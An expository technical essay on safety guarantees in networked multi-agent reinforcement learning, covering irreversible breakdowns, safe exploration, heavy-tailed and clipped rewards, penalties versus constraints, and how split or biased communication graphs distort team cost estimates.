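Suppose a team earns 1 per step while it works, breaks down with probability p at each step, and is never repaired. Its long-run average reward is 0 for every positive p, because it works for only a finite time and earns nothing afterward. The average is 1 only when p = 0.

| Chance of breakdown per step | Average reward without repairs | Discounted value without repairs (γ = 0.99) | Average reward if repairs take 100 steps on average | Chance of working for 1,000 steps without a breakdown |
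|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0 | about 91 | about 0.91 | about 37% |
| 0.01 | 0 | about 50 | 0.50 | about 0.004% |

A learner that reduces p from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the team last ten times as long, but its average reward stays at 0. The gradient of the average reward is zero at every positive p, so it gives the learner no information about how to avoid the breakdown. If the risk comes from the agents' own actions, requiring every action to have a positive probability also makes p = 0 unreachable.

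A team with more agents usually has more ways to break down. If each of ten robots fails with probability 0.001 per step and the team needs all of them, the team's p is about 0.01, which moves the team from the second row of the table to the third.

The discounted value, 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), does fall as p rises, but how much it falls depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose a safe policy earns 1 per step forever, while a faster one earns 1.1 per step but breaks the team with probability 0.001 at each step. At γ = 0.99, the safe policy is worth 100 and the faster one 100.1, so a learner would choose the faster one, although the team would last only 1,000 steps on average. At γ = 0.999, the safe policy is worth 1,000 and the faster one about 550, so the learner would choose the safe one. The designer's choice of γ, often made to keep learning stable, therefore determines how much risk of permanent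 loss the agents accept.

### Repairs and resets

If a repair arrives with probability q at each step after a breakdown, the team can resume work and the chain is ergodic again. The average reward is then q/(p + q). With q = 0.01 and p = 0.001 it is about 0.91, and halving p raises it to about 0.95, so following the gradient now makes the team more cautious. In a breakdown, the team loses the reward it would have earned during the repair, which here takes 100 steps on average.

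Multiplying the discounted values in the table by 0.01 gives per-step averages that nearly equal the averages with repairs. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore gives a permanent breakdown about the same weight as a 100-step outage.

Theorems for discounted and episodic learning don't need ergodicity to define their objectives, because the discounted sum and the total over an episode are finite even if the team crashes. But many of these theorems assume that the team can be reset during learning, which is easy in a simulator. An episodic learner returns to a starting state after each episode, however the episode ended. The finite-time bound of Lu, Zhang and colleagues requires each update to average over many simulated runs, each starting with a working team.

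After training, the team may work in a place where nobody can reset it. If training episodes last 100 steps, a crash at step 90 loses the team only ten steps of reward, even if the real team is meant to work for years. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, so a learner that compares single trips chooses the direct one. It can then expect about 99 deliveries and 8,910 points before someone destroys the robot. On the safe route, the robot passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

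Other guarantees do without resets by changing the measure of success. Plaut and colleagues point to theorems that compare the learner with a good policy only on the states the learner reaches. Once a learner has chosen Hell, every action is equally bad, so it does as well as possible from then on and meets the guarantee. Such a guarantee can be useful where all errors are small, but it does not protect against a catastrophe.

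### Rare dangers

Even if the team can recover from every accident, a danger it rarely meets can make a guarantee useless. In Koppel and colleagues' bound, the constant τ must grow as the team's rarest state becomes rarer. If there are 1,000 states and a careful policy spends one step in a million in a hazardous one, τ must be at least one million, which alone multiplies the number of samples by 10¹².

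Their algorithm runs for (τ·t_mix)²·|S||A| steps. For two agents with four actions each and a mixing time of 100, this is 1.6 × 10²⁰ steps, or about 5,000 years at a billion steps per second. The bound is an upper limit on the steps needed to learn, so the algorithm might learn much faster in practice, but an operator could not tell from the theorem whether it had.

Entering a smaller τ doesn't solve the problem. The algorithm keeps every state in its learned occupancy tables above a minimum share of time that τ sets. With τ = 4, each table has the team spending at least one step in 2,000 in the hazardous state, so the algorithm can't represent any policy careful enough to spend less time there.

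Slow repairs increase the other factor, the mixing time. In the breakdown example, a broken team is still broken after t steps with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. If breakdowns are rare, the mixing time is roughly the number of steps this probability takes to fall to 1/4, which is about 1.4 times the average repair time. Repairs that take 10,000 steps instead of 100 therefore multiply the number of samples in the bound by about 10,000. The bound grows toward infinity as repairs take longer, and a permanent crash is the limiting case.

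The asymptotic theorems have no such factor, but their critics can still be inaccurate in rare states. The critic's equation weights errors by how often each state occurs, so errors in the hazardous state get only a millionth of the total weight. A critic with few features will mostly fit the ordinary states, and its estimate for the hazardous state can be badly wrong even at the exact solution that the theorem guarantees.

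Part of the difficulty is practical, because rare hazards take a long time to observe. A learner that enters a hazard once in a million steps on average needs about three million steps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Designers can save time by starting simulated runs in the hazardous state, but only if they already know about the hazard.

### Averages over runs and averages over time

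Baumann and colleagues also apply the word "ergodic" to rewards. They call a reward process ergodic if the average reward over many runs at any given step equals the average over time in a single endless run. Whether the two are equal matters to an operator who has one team and can't average its results with those of a thousand others.

Baumann and colleagues prove that rewards are ergodic if the chain of states is finite and ergodic, its starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution, and rewards depend only on transitions between states. The converse is false. Suppose there are several states, but a team never leaves its initial state and earns 1 at every step. Its rewards are ergodic, although its chain of states is not.

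A simple gamble shows how far the averages can diverge. A player starts with 100 and flips a fair coin each round. The money grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. The expected factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the expected amount after 1,000 rounds is about 1.5 × 10²³. But a typical run has about as many heads as tails, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 1,000 rounds with equal numbers of each, the player has about 10⁻²¹. A tiny share of lucky runs accounts for nearly all of the expected value.

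Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested whether a learning algorithm falls into this trap. They used proximal policy optimization, a widely used method, to train an agent that chose what fraction of its money to stake in each round. In 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, the median agent turned its initial 100 into 0.00025. When they instead trained the agent on changes in the logarithm of its money, the median final amount was 5,645. This agrees with the theory, in which staking everything maximises the expected amount, while staking a quarter maximises the expected logarithm and makes the money grow by about 0.6% per round in the long run.

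The 2023 paper also describes a two-state chain, with reward +1 in one state and −1 in the other, as a case of ergodic states with non-ergodic rewards. This seems to be a mistake, because although the total reward wanders further and further from zero, the average reward per step converges to zero, which is also the expected reward. The theorem in the 2026 paper implies the same.

The theorems for networked agents don't apply to the coin gamble, because the money has no upper bound and its distribution keeps changing. Real tasks can resemble the gamble if today's gains determine how much the agents can gain tomorrow. One example is a fleet that buys new robots with its earnings, and Baumann and colleagues mention biological and chemical growth. They explain that switching to the average-reward objective doesn't help, because it still takes an expectation over runs before it averages over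 time.

One remedy is the logarithm, which suits this particular gamble. The 2023 paper also gives a way to learn a suitable transformation from a record of returns. *Beyond expected value* (2025) combines the usual expected reward with an estimate of the growth rate in a single run, weighted by a parameter λ between 0 and 1. According to Baumann and colleagues, researchers have so far tried these methods only in fairly simple environments, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

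The growth rate is a poor guide to permanent crashes, though. If a crash wipes out everything, the logarithm of what is left is minus infinity, so the expected growth rate is minus infinity for every positive p. A learner maximizing this rate would avoid any risk of ruin if it could, but it would have no reason to prefer a risk of 0.001 to one of 0.01. The average reward had the same defect in the breakdown example.

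In a team, an agent's rewards can also drift while its teammates are still learning, even if its own policy stays fixed, so past averages may not predict future ones. Baumann and colleagues count this among the causes of non-ergodic rewards, and the 2023 paper lists multi-agent learning as future work.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel allow for irreversible accidents in the environment and restrict how the learner explores. The learner has a home state and a belief, which is a probability distribution over how the environment might work. It may use only δ-safe exploration policies, meaning that if someone recalls the learner at a random time, a return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ. For example, a helicopter following a δ-safe policy can land safely with probability at least δ when the experiment ends at a random time.

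The definition applies to policies because a list of forbidden states or actions would not be enough. An action with a small chance of disaster may be acceptable once but not a hundred times. The return policy also can't depend on knowledge the learner lacks. Suppose the way home from some place is either up or left, with equal probability, and a wrong turn is fatal. A safe route exists in both cases, but the learner doesn't know which one to take, so it shouldn't go to that place.

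Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace δ-safety with a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The stricter condition uses the average transition probabilities under the belief and subtracts a penalty wherever the belief is uncertain. The learner first computes the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that satisfies the stricter condition. In one of their grid worlds, this method overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two, so the learner was more cautious than necessary.

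They tested the method on a simulated rover with real terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. An explorer without the safety condition soon got stuck in one, after reducing the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units of entropy. The reduction was 7,680 with δ = 0.98, 12,660 with δ = 0.90 and 35,975 with δ = 0.70. Moderate caution thus improved exploration, because a stuck rover gathers little new information. However, computing time rose from 1.6 to 5.9 seconds per step at δ = 0.98.

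Being able to return is not enough if the route is dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which also uses Martian terrain, therefore requires the rover both to stay in safe states and to be able to return. Without the return requirement, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With only the return requirement, the method classified every state as reachable. The full method explored more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach.

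These guarantees depend on the belief, so if the prior gives too little probability to loose sand, the true chance of returning may be well below δ. The risk also accumulates across missions. A rover that used the full 2% allowance on each of 35 independent missions would more likely than not fail to return from at least one.

Both methods concern a single agent, and the condition would be harder for a team to meet. If each of ten robots returns with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all ten return with probability 0.82. Their chances may also depend on one another, for instance when one robot blocks a corridor that another needs. A decentralized team would have to compute a joint return policy by exchanging messages, possibly while the robots are far apart.

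### Asking for help

A learner can also get the missing knowledge from someone else. Plaut and colleagues observe that researchers who allow for catastrophes in constrained decision processes usually give the agent this knowledge in advance. Some assume that the agent knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, while others assume that it knows a completely safe policy and that resets occur periodically.

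Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what he or she would do in the current state. Their objective is the chance of surviving the whole run, which is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Unlike the average reward, this objective distinguishes between levels of risk. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of survival is 37% if the risk per step is 0.001 and nearly zero if it is 0.01. They prove that in general any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

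The 2025 paper extends this to maximising reward in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. It measures success by regret, which is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's from the same starting state. Under its assumptions, the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor both go to zero as the run gets longer.

The algorithm has a default learner that predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers. Before taking the predicted action, the agent checks the earlier states where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If the most similar of these states lies within a distance ε of the current one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor again, follows the answer and stores it. For this to be safe, an action that was right in one state must be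 nearly as safe in a similar state. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. Formally, using the mentor's action from state s′ in state s may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. The agent needs a reliable measure of distance, but it doesn't need to know L.

Such a measure is hard to find. Two X-rays with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually call for the same treatment, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an encoding that records only size will make them look more similar than they are. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would distinguish the two cases, and that detecting unfamiliar states is easier than building a complete encoding. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes a working detector.

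The number of requests also rises steeply with the number of dimensions n that describe a state. In the bound for avoiding catastrophe, it grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. If we ignore constants, a robot whose state is its position on a plane (n = 2) makes about 100,000 requests in its first million steps, a rate of 10%. Ten robots on a plane have a joint state with 20 dimensions and make about 720,000 requests, a rate of 72%. Their rate would fall to 10% only if the run lasted 10⁴² steps. The guarantee is therefore much more useful for one agent in a simple environment than for a team.

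The agent learns to do only about as well as the mentor, so if the mentor's policy leads to crashes, the agent's may too. For a team, the mentor would also have to judge joint actions. Each robot could instead decide from its own surroundings whether to ask for help, which would keep n small. But if two vehicles each approach a junction in a familiar way, neither would ask, even if they had never arrived there at the same time.

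## What happens when rewards or penalties are very large or unbounded?

The simplest way to discourage an accident is to attach a large penalty to it. Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, which allows a penalty of any finite size. In a finite model with finite penalties and bounded noise, rewards are always bounded, so the size of the bound matters more than whether one exists.

Lu and colleagues assume bounded rewards and costs because physical systems commonly produce finite responses. Their condition, as written, limits rewards only from above, so an unbounded penalty would satisfy it. They presumably mean to bound the absolute value, since large penalties make their gradient estimates as noisy as large rewards do.

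### What the bound does in the proofs

If no reward is larger than r in absolute value, no discounted value can be larger than r/(1 − γ), which is 100r at γ = 0.99. The same bound lets an algorithm cut simulated runs short. With r = 1, rewards after about the first 690 steps change the value by less than 0.1. With r = 10,000, the runs have to last about 1,600 steps for the same accuracy, which is still practical.

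Other requirements grow much faster with r. The gradient estimate of Lu and colleagues multiplies rewards by terms that depend on the policy, and its length is at most r·G′/(1 − γ)², where G′ bounds those terms. The bound on its variance so grows in proportion to r². If r rises from 1 to 10,000, each update must average over 100 million times as many runs to keep the same bound on the variance.

Large rewards or penalties also make a critic's estimates jump. If a critic with a fixed step size of 0.1 values an action at 1, a single penalty of 10,000 moves the estimate to about −999. If the agent keeps taking the action and receives a reward of 1 each time, the estimate becomes positive again after 66 more tries. Shrinking the step size over time eventually damps these jumps, but early in training the jumps can dominate what the agent learns.

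Finite-time proofs use concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that an average of samples lies far from the true mean. Many of these bounds depend on the range of the samples, so a large penalty weakens a guarantee most at this step.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1 each time but causes a collision once in 10,000 uses. A collision penalty of P lowers the average reward per use by P/10,000, so P must exceed 10,000 to deter the agents. The penalty may have to be larger in a team. If all ten agents gain 1 from each use of the shortcut but only one is penalised for a collision, P must exceed 100,000 before the shortcut lowers the team's average reward.

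Suppose an operator wants to estimate the shortcut's average reward to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the rewards, r, requires r²·ln(40)/(2 × 0.1²) independent samples. That is about 184 samples if the range is 1 and about 18 billion if it is 10,000.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which is much smaller than the maximum possible for this range because collisions are rare. With P = 10,000, the variance is about 10,000, and the number of samples required falls to about 7.6 million. The table compares both inequalities with Chebyshev's, which uses only the variance.

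| Inequality | Samples for a 5% chance of a larger error | Samples for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | about 18 billion | about 73 billion |
| Chebyshev | 20 million | 1 trillion |
| Bernstein | about 7.6 million | about 30 million |

The last column matters because many theorems, including that of Lu and colleagues, bound only an expected squared error. Markov's inequality turns such a bound into a bound on the probability of a large error, and Chebyshev's inequality is the same step applied to an average. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), a survey, calls this the naive route because the failure probability shrinks only polynomially. An operator who needs high confidence therefore needs many more samples or has to accept a much looser error bound.

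All these guarantees still hold when the penalty is large, but few operators can collect billions of samples of one manoeuvre. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help. Koppel and colleagues require rewards between 0 and 1. Dividing every reward by 10,000 meets this requirement, but it also shrinks the error the team can tolerate, ε, by the same factor. Their sample count grows with 1/ε², so it rises by a factor of 100 million.

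Many of these samples are needed only because the estimate must be accurate to within 0.1. To decide against the shortcut, the operator needs only the sign of its average reward. With P = 20,000, the average is about −1, and Bernstein's inequality gives about 344,000 samples for an error below 1. As P grows further, this number falls toward 98,000, at which about ten collisions are expected. It can't fall below that, because the agents learn nothing about the danger until they collide. After 1,000 uses, there is a 90% chance that no collision has happened, in which case the shortcut looks purely beneficial, however large the penalty is.

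### Costs with no upper limit

In some tasks, penalties have no upper bound. Control engineers often penalize the square of a deviation, such as the gap between two vehicles' actual and target distance. If a controller multiplies the deviation by a at each step, and random disturbances with variance 1 add to it, the average penalty is 1/(1 − a²) for a below 1. This is about 5 at a = 0.9 and about 50 at a = 0.99, and the average becomes infinite when a is 1 or more.

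The expected discounted cost can be finite despite this instability. At a = 1.004 and γ = 0.99, a vehicle that starts with no deviation has an expected discounted cost of about 48,000, yet its typical deviation is about 600 after 1,000 steps and keeps growing.

Deviations can also grow from one agent to the next. If each vehicle in a line deviates 1.1 times as much as the one ahead, the 50th deviates about 107 times as much as the first. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the deviation, the 50th vehicle's penalty is more than 11,000 times as large as the first's. A bound that holds for two vehicles may therefore be useless for 50.

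Queues raise a similar problem. In the simplest standard model, the average number of customers in the system is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. The average is 9 at ρ = 0.9 and 99 at ρ = 0.99. When ρ is 1 or more, there is no finite average and the chain of queue lengths has no stationary distribution, so ergodicity fails along with boundedness.

When rewards or penalties are unbounded, the theory usually replaces the bound with a stability condition. Some measure of the state, such as the queue length, must fall on average whenever it is large. Whether this holds depends on the policy as well as the environment, and agents try bad policies while they learn. Suppose cars reach one arm of a junction with probability 0.6 per step, and one car can leave at each green light. A policy that shows green half the time lets the queue grow by about 100 cars in 1,000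 steps. A good policy would keep the junction stable, but a theorem that requires stability under every policy doesn't apply. If designers already know some stable policies, they can restrict learning to those.

They can also cap the modeled queue at, say, 100 cars. This makes the state space finite and the penalties bounded again, but a real queue of 1,000 cars then receives no larger penalty than one of 100.

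### Learning from heavy-tailed rewards

Even a stable system can occasionally produce enormous rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Some heavy-tailed distributions have a finite mean but an infinite variance, so even Chebyshev's inequality gives no useful bound. In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) mention transmission times in wireless networks and the running times of programs that solve logic problems as examples of heavy-tailed quantities.

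In one experiment, ordinary temporal-difference learning ran on a random chain of 64 states with Pareto-distributed noise in the rewards. This noise has a mean of 3.5 before centring, exceeds 100 about once in 630 draws, and has infinite variance. The critic's average error didn't vanish and sometimes grew, even though the algorithm used small steps, averaged its estimates and kept the parameters within a fixed region.

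One remedy for very large rewards is to skip any update whose length exceeds a limit b_t at step t, and to raise this limit over time. If the expected value of |reward|^(1+p) is finite for some p between 0 and 1, the limit can be b_t = (ut)^(1/(1+p)), where u is an upper bound on the expected value of the update's length raised to the power 1+p. Early on, the low limit removes outliers that would outweigh the few samples collected so far. As the limit rises, the bias from skipping updates disappears.

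With this change, the bound on the mean squared error after T steps shrinks like 1/T^(p/(1+p)). Reducing the bound tenfold takes 100 times as many steps if the variance is finite (p = 1), and more than 3,000 times as many for the Pareto noise in the paper's test. The theorem still requires an ergodic chain and average rewards between −1 and 1 in every state. It also assumes that the critic's features can represent the true values exactly; otherwise an approximation error remains.

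Learning a policy is harder still. Cayci and Eryilmaz's full actor-critic method needs on the order of 1/ε^(4+2/p) samples, so halving the error takes 64 times as many at p = 1 and 512 times as many at p = 0.4. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) notes that most theory assumes deterministic rewards and treats the transitions as the hard part, but that under heavy tails the rewards may be harder to learn.

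Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, use a median-of-means estimator, which divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. A few extreme samples can therefore spoil only a few groups. Their method needs rewards with finite variance and tolerates an adversary who has probability ε of replacing each reward. They show that such an adversary can steer ordinary temporal-difference learning to any value. The error of their method falls with more data until only a remainder of order ε is left, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid such a remainder.

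### When the outlier is the accident

These methods limit the effect of extreme rewards, which may be the most important ones in a safety task. In the shortcut example with P = 10,000, setting p = 1 and u = 10,000 in Cayci and Eryilmaz's rule gives a limit of 100√t, so the algorithm skips updates of size 10,000 until step 10,000. By then the agent has had one collision on average and learned nothing from it. If the designer underestimates the danger and sets u to 100, the algorithm skips these updates for a million steps, during which the agent has about 100 collisions.

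Taking medians has the same effect. In groups of 1,000 uses, about 90% of the groups contain no collision and average exactly 1. The median of the group averages is then almost certainly 1, although the true mean is 0. The theory allows this error, because the standard deviation is 100 and an average of 1,000 samples typically misses the true mean by about 3. Each group needs nearly 7,000 uses before half of the groups contain a collision.

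A learner that receives only rewards also can't tell real collisions from a faulty sensor that reports −10,000 at the same rate. Separate evidence, such as a contact sensor or an inspection of the vehicle, can distinguish them.

A growing limit eventually lets accidents affect what the agents learn, but many practical systems clip rewards to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. This satisfies the boundedness assumption and keeps the updates small, but it changes the problem. When the reward for a collision is clipped to −1, collisions lower the shortcut's average reward by only 0.0001 per use, so the agents learn to take it. Clipping also gives all accidents beyond the limit the same penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a scratch and 100,000 for a fatal crash, and that one route has a 2% risk of a scratch while another has a 1% risk of a fatal crash. The true expected penalties are 0.2 and 1,000.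 If rewards are clipped at −10, they become 0.2 and 0.1, and the agents prefer the route with the risk of a fatal crash. A convergence theorem can hold exactly for the clipped rewards, but its guarantee does not apply to the original task.

### Heavy tails in a team

There still seems to be no convergence theorem for networked actor-critic learning with heavy-tailed rewards. The two nearest results are for multi-armed bandits, a simpler problem in which agents choose repeatedly among the same options and there is no changing state. In *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Fully Heavy-tailed Dynamics* (Wang and Xu, 2025), agents on sparse random graphs share estimates of rewards that may have infinite variance. When the agents' rewards differ, the total loss compared with the best option grows only like M·log T for M agents and T rounds. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards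 and Information Asymmetry* (Feng, Parada and colleagues, 2026) achieves close to centralized rates even when agents can't see each other's actions. Neither result covers actions that change what happens later, and most accidents come from such actions.

The other problem is distributed optimisation, where each agent has noisy gradients of its own objective and the team minimises the average of these objectives. *Distributed Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2023) combines a consensus step with clipping, in which an agent shortens any gradient longer than a set length τ to that length. *High Probability Convergence of Distributed Clipped Stochastic Gradient Descent with Heavy-tailed Noise* (Yang, Lu and Wang, 2025) proves that a method of this type converges with high probability.

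Local clipping can greatly reduce the influence of the agent with the most to lose. Suppose three robots share a speed setting. Going slightly faster would improve the reward of two of them at a rate of 1 each and worsen the third's at a rate of 10, because the third robot gets hit. The slopes add up to −8, so the team should slow down. If each robot first scales its slope to length 1, the sum is +1 and the team speeds up. *Decentralized Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Jakovetić and Kar, 2025) proves that this kind of local normalisation can keep a team arbitrarily far from a solution, even without noise.

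In their own method, each agent smooths its gradient over time and uses messages from its neighbours to track the team's average gradient before normalising. The three robots would normalise the average slope of −8/3 and slow down. For noise with infinite variance, the method achieves the best possible rate in the number of steps. *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) points out that the rate is optimal only in how the number of samples depends on the target accuracy.

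Yu and colleagues also trained a small language model on eight simulated nodes. In this experiment, a guarantee under heavy tails was a poor predictor of how well a method worked. On a ring, their method reached a validation loss of 0.258. A simple clipping method without such a guarantee reached 0.253, while two older methods with one stayed above 5.6, no better than plain gradient descent.

Zhang and colleagues note that their critic's update is not the gradient of any well-defined objective, so these optimisation theorems don't transfer directly to it. The method of Lu and colleagues suits the theorems better because it already follows policy gradients and tracks their average across the team. Applying the theorems there would still require handling the constraints and the bias from cutting runs short.

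### A penalty or a constraint?

To set a penalty for collisions, the designer must know how bad a collision is in units of reward. Agents will accept collisions if the penalty is too small and may stop working if it is too large. For example, if the penalty is 10 million and each trip has an unavoidable one-in-a-million risk of collision, the expected penalty is 10 per trip. A robot that receives a reward of 5 per delivery then does better by staying parked.

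A constraint instead limits how often collisions may happen. If each collision counts as a cost of 1, the costs have a range of 1 however severe a collision is. A limit is easier to specify than a penalty when a regulator or operator has an acceptable accident rate in mind, but it doesn't make collisions easier to learn about. Estimating a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value takes about 344,000 samples, the same number as with the penalty of 20,000, because only the units have changed.

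Large numbers also return during training with a primal-dual method, which deters the shortcut only once the multiplier on collisions exceeds 10,000. From then on, the policy learns from rewards as widely spread as before. Lu and colleagues assume that the multipliers are capped, and the cap must be above 10,000 for the method to deter the shortcut.

Lu and colleagues used both a penalty and a constraint in their navigation experiment. Two agents that came too close received a reward of −1, which the paper calls a large negative reward, and a separate constraint rewarded distance between agents. Their method kept the agents much further apart, by the constraint's measure, than a method without the constraint, and earned similar task rewards. This suggests that a penalty of −1 was too weak. Their main comparison includes no larger penalty, so it doesn't show that a constraint works better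 than a well-chosen penalty.

A limit on expected loss still treats one loss of 100 the same as a hundred losses of 1. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) warns that combining agents' estimates in a way that emphasizes expected return can also obscure the tails that matter for safety. A designer could instead limit how often losses exceed a threshold. Each loss is then recorded as 0 or 1, so the recorded values are bounded even if the losses have infinite variance. A single threshold would treat all losses above it as equally bad, as clipping does, so the designer would need several, for instance at 10, 1,000 and 100,000, and would allow losses to exceed the higher ones less often. The highest threshold would need the most data to check, because losses that large are the rarest.

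## What happens when the communication graph splits, lags or carries false messages?

Networked agents learn about one another's rewards and costs only through the consensus step, so recording a loss correctly doesn't help if it never reaches the other agents. The theorems therefore have to assume a lot about how messages travel.

### How fast agreement spreads

Let x be the vector of the agents' estimates of some quantity and W the weight matrix, so a consensus step replaces x with Wx. If W is symmetric and each row sums to one, each step leaves the average of the estimates unchanged and multiplies the vector of deviations from that average by W.

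Any such list of deviations is a sum of eigenvectors, which are lists that W only rescales. The eigenvector with all entries equal has eigenvalue 1, but the deviations contain none of it because they add up to zero. The other parts shrink because each round multiplies them by their eigenvalues. The slowest shrinks by a factor of σ, the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so after t rounds the disagreement is at most σᵗ times its initial size.

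When four agents communicate along a line with Metropolis weights, every link has weight 1/3, and the weight matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.805, 0.333 and −0.138. Cutting the disagreement a hundredfold therefore takes up to 22 rounds. If all four can talk to each other, every weight is 1/4 and they agree after one round. The number of rounds for a line grows with the square of the number of agents, so ten agents need about 139 rounds and a hundred about 14,000.

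If new rewards push the agents' estimates apart by β in each round, the disagreement can settle at up to βσ/(1−σ), which is about 4β for the line of four and about 3,000β for the line of a hundred. Disagreement in a sparse network can therefore stay large for a long time even if the step sizes shrink.

General bounds are more pessimistic because they must hold for the worst graph. The sample bound of Koppel and colleagues has a shrinkage factor of (1 − η/(4n²))^(1/B), with η, n and B as before. For four agents with η = 1/3 and B = 1, the factor is 0.995, or about 880 rounds instead of 22.

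### A team cut in two

Suppose the same four agents in a line have average safety costs of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, and the team mean must not exceed 0.1. The true mean is 0.2, twice the limit. The second agent detects the violation after one round, when its estimate rises to 0.133. The first agent's estimate passes 0.1 after five rounds.

If the middle link fails, the weight matrix splits into two blocks, each with its own eigenvalue of 1, so σ is 1 and the disagreement between the pairs never shrinks. The first pair agrees on a cost of 0 and the second on 0.4. With a primal-dual method, the first pair's multiplier on the constraint falls to zero, and the pair learns as if there were no constraint, even if its actions cause the second pair's costs, for instance by blocking a corridor. The second pair keeps raising its multiplier. If it brings its costs down to 0.1, the true team mean is 0.05,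 and it has given up more reward than the budget required.

Neither pair can tell from its own messages that anything is wrong, because neighbours agree and a convergence test that compares their estimates would pass. One remedy is for the agents to average a second number that starts at 1 for one agent and at 0 for the rest. In a connected team of four, this number tends to 1/4 everywhere, but after the split it tends to 1/2 in that agent's pair and 0 in the other. The agents would have to restart this test regularly to catch new splits.

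### Three kinds of connectivity

The theorems use different conditions to rule out a lasting split, and each suits different outages.

| The graph is connected | Outages this allows | Outages this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| at every step | Loss of a spare link while another route remains | Any split, even for one round |
| over every window of B steps | Radios that take turns sleeping, or a relay drone that passes at least once every B steps | Random outages with no maximum length |
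| on average at each step, whatever happened before | Random interference, with outages of any length | Fixed schedules, and walls or jammers that are certain to block a needed link |

An unreliable link is far better than none. Suppose the middle link of the line works in each round with probability 1/2, independently of the past. The root-mean-square disagreement then falls a hundredfold in about 34 rounds, compared with 22 with a perfect link. If the link works in only one round in a hundred on average, the same drop takes about 1,650 rounds.

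Outages often come in bursts, though. A link that switches between working and failing with probability 0.01 per round works half the time overall, but after a failure it has only a 1% chance of working in the next round. The proof of the 2018 theorem has to use this 1% because it requires disagreement to shrink regardless of what happened before. The theorem still holds, but the rate derived from its proof is no better than for the link that works one time in a hundred.

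### When danger also blocks messages

Condition a.4 of the 2018 theorem, which requires the weights to be independent of the upcoming rewards given the past, gets less attention than connectivity. Zhang and colleagues justify it by saying that random link failures and gossip schemes are usually irrelevant to rewards. This is reasonable for ordinary radio interference, but much less so when a robot drives behind a collapsed wall or into a jammed area, because the same cause then creates the danger and blocks the messages.

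Suppose agents report the cost of each step to one another. One agent has a cost of 1 on 10% of its steps and 0 on the rest, but its reports of the 1s never arrive. The other agents receive only zeros, so they estimate its average cost as 0 instead of 0.1, and more data will not correct this bias.

A consensus method is more forgiving, because an agent adds the cost to its own estimate and can pass it on later. If every link works in both directions or not at all, and both ends use the same weight, the rows and columns of the weight matrix sum to one in every round. The team's average estimate is then correct however strongly the losses depend on the costs. The bad news arrives late, but it does arrive. (Real radios can't fully guarantee this symmetry. One end may receive a message while the other end's reply gets lost, and so may any acknowledgement of the reply.)

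Because the 2018 theorem requires balanced columns only on average, a.4 matters a great deal. Suppose two agents use broadcast gossip, and the listener always moves halfway toward the estimate it hears. Agent 1 has a cost of 1 in half of the rounds, at random, and agent 2 never has a cost, so the team's mean cost is 0.25. If a coin toss decides who transmits, both agents' estimates end up close to 0.25.

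But suppose that whatever causes the cost also silences agent 1's transmitter, so that agent 2 transmits in the costly rounds and agent 1 in the others. Each still transmits half of the time, and conditions a.1 to a.3 still hold. However, agent 1's correction gets a weight of 1/4 in the team's average estimate in the costly rounds, instead of the correct 1/2, and 3/4 in the rounds when it has no cost to report. With small steps, both agents' estimates settle near 0.125, half the true cost. A team with a budget of 0.2 would conclude that it was well within its limit, although its true cost of 0.25 exceeds it.

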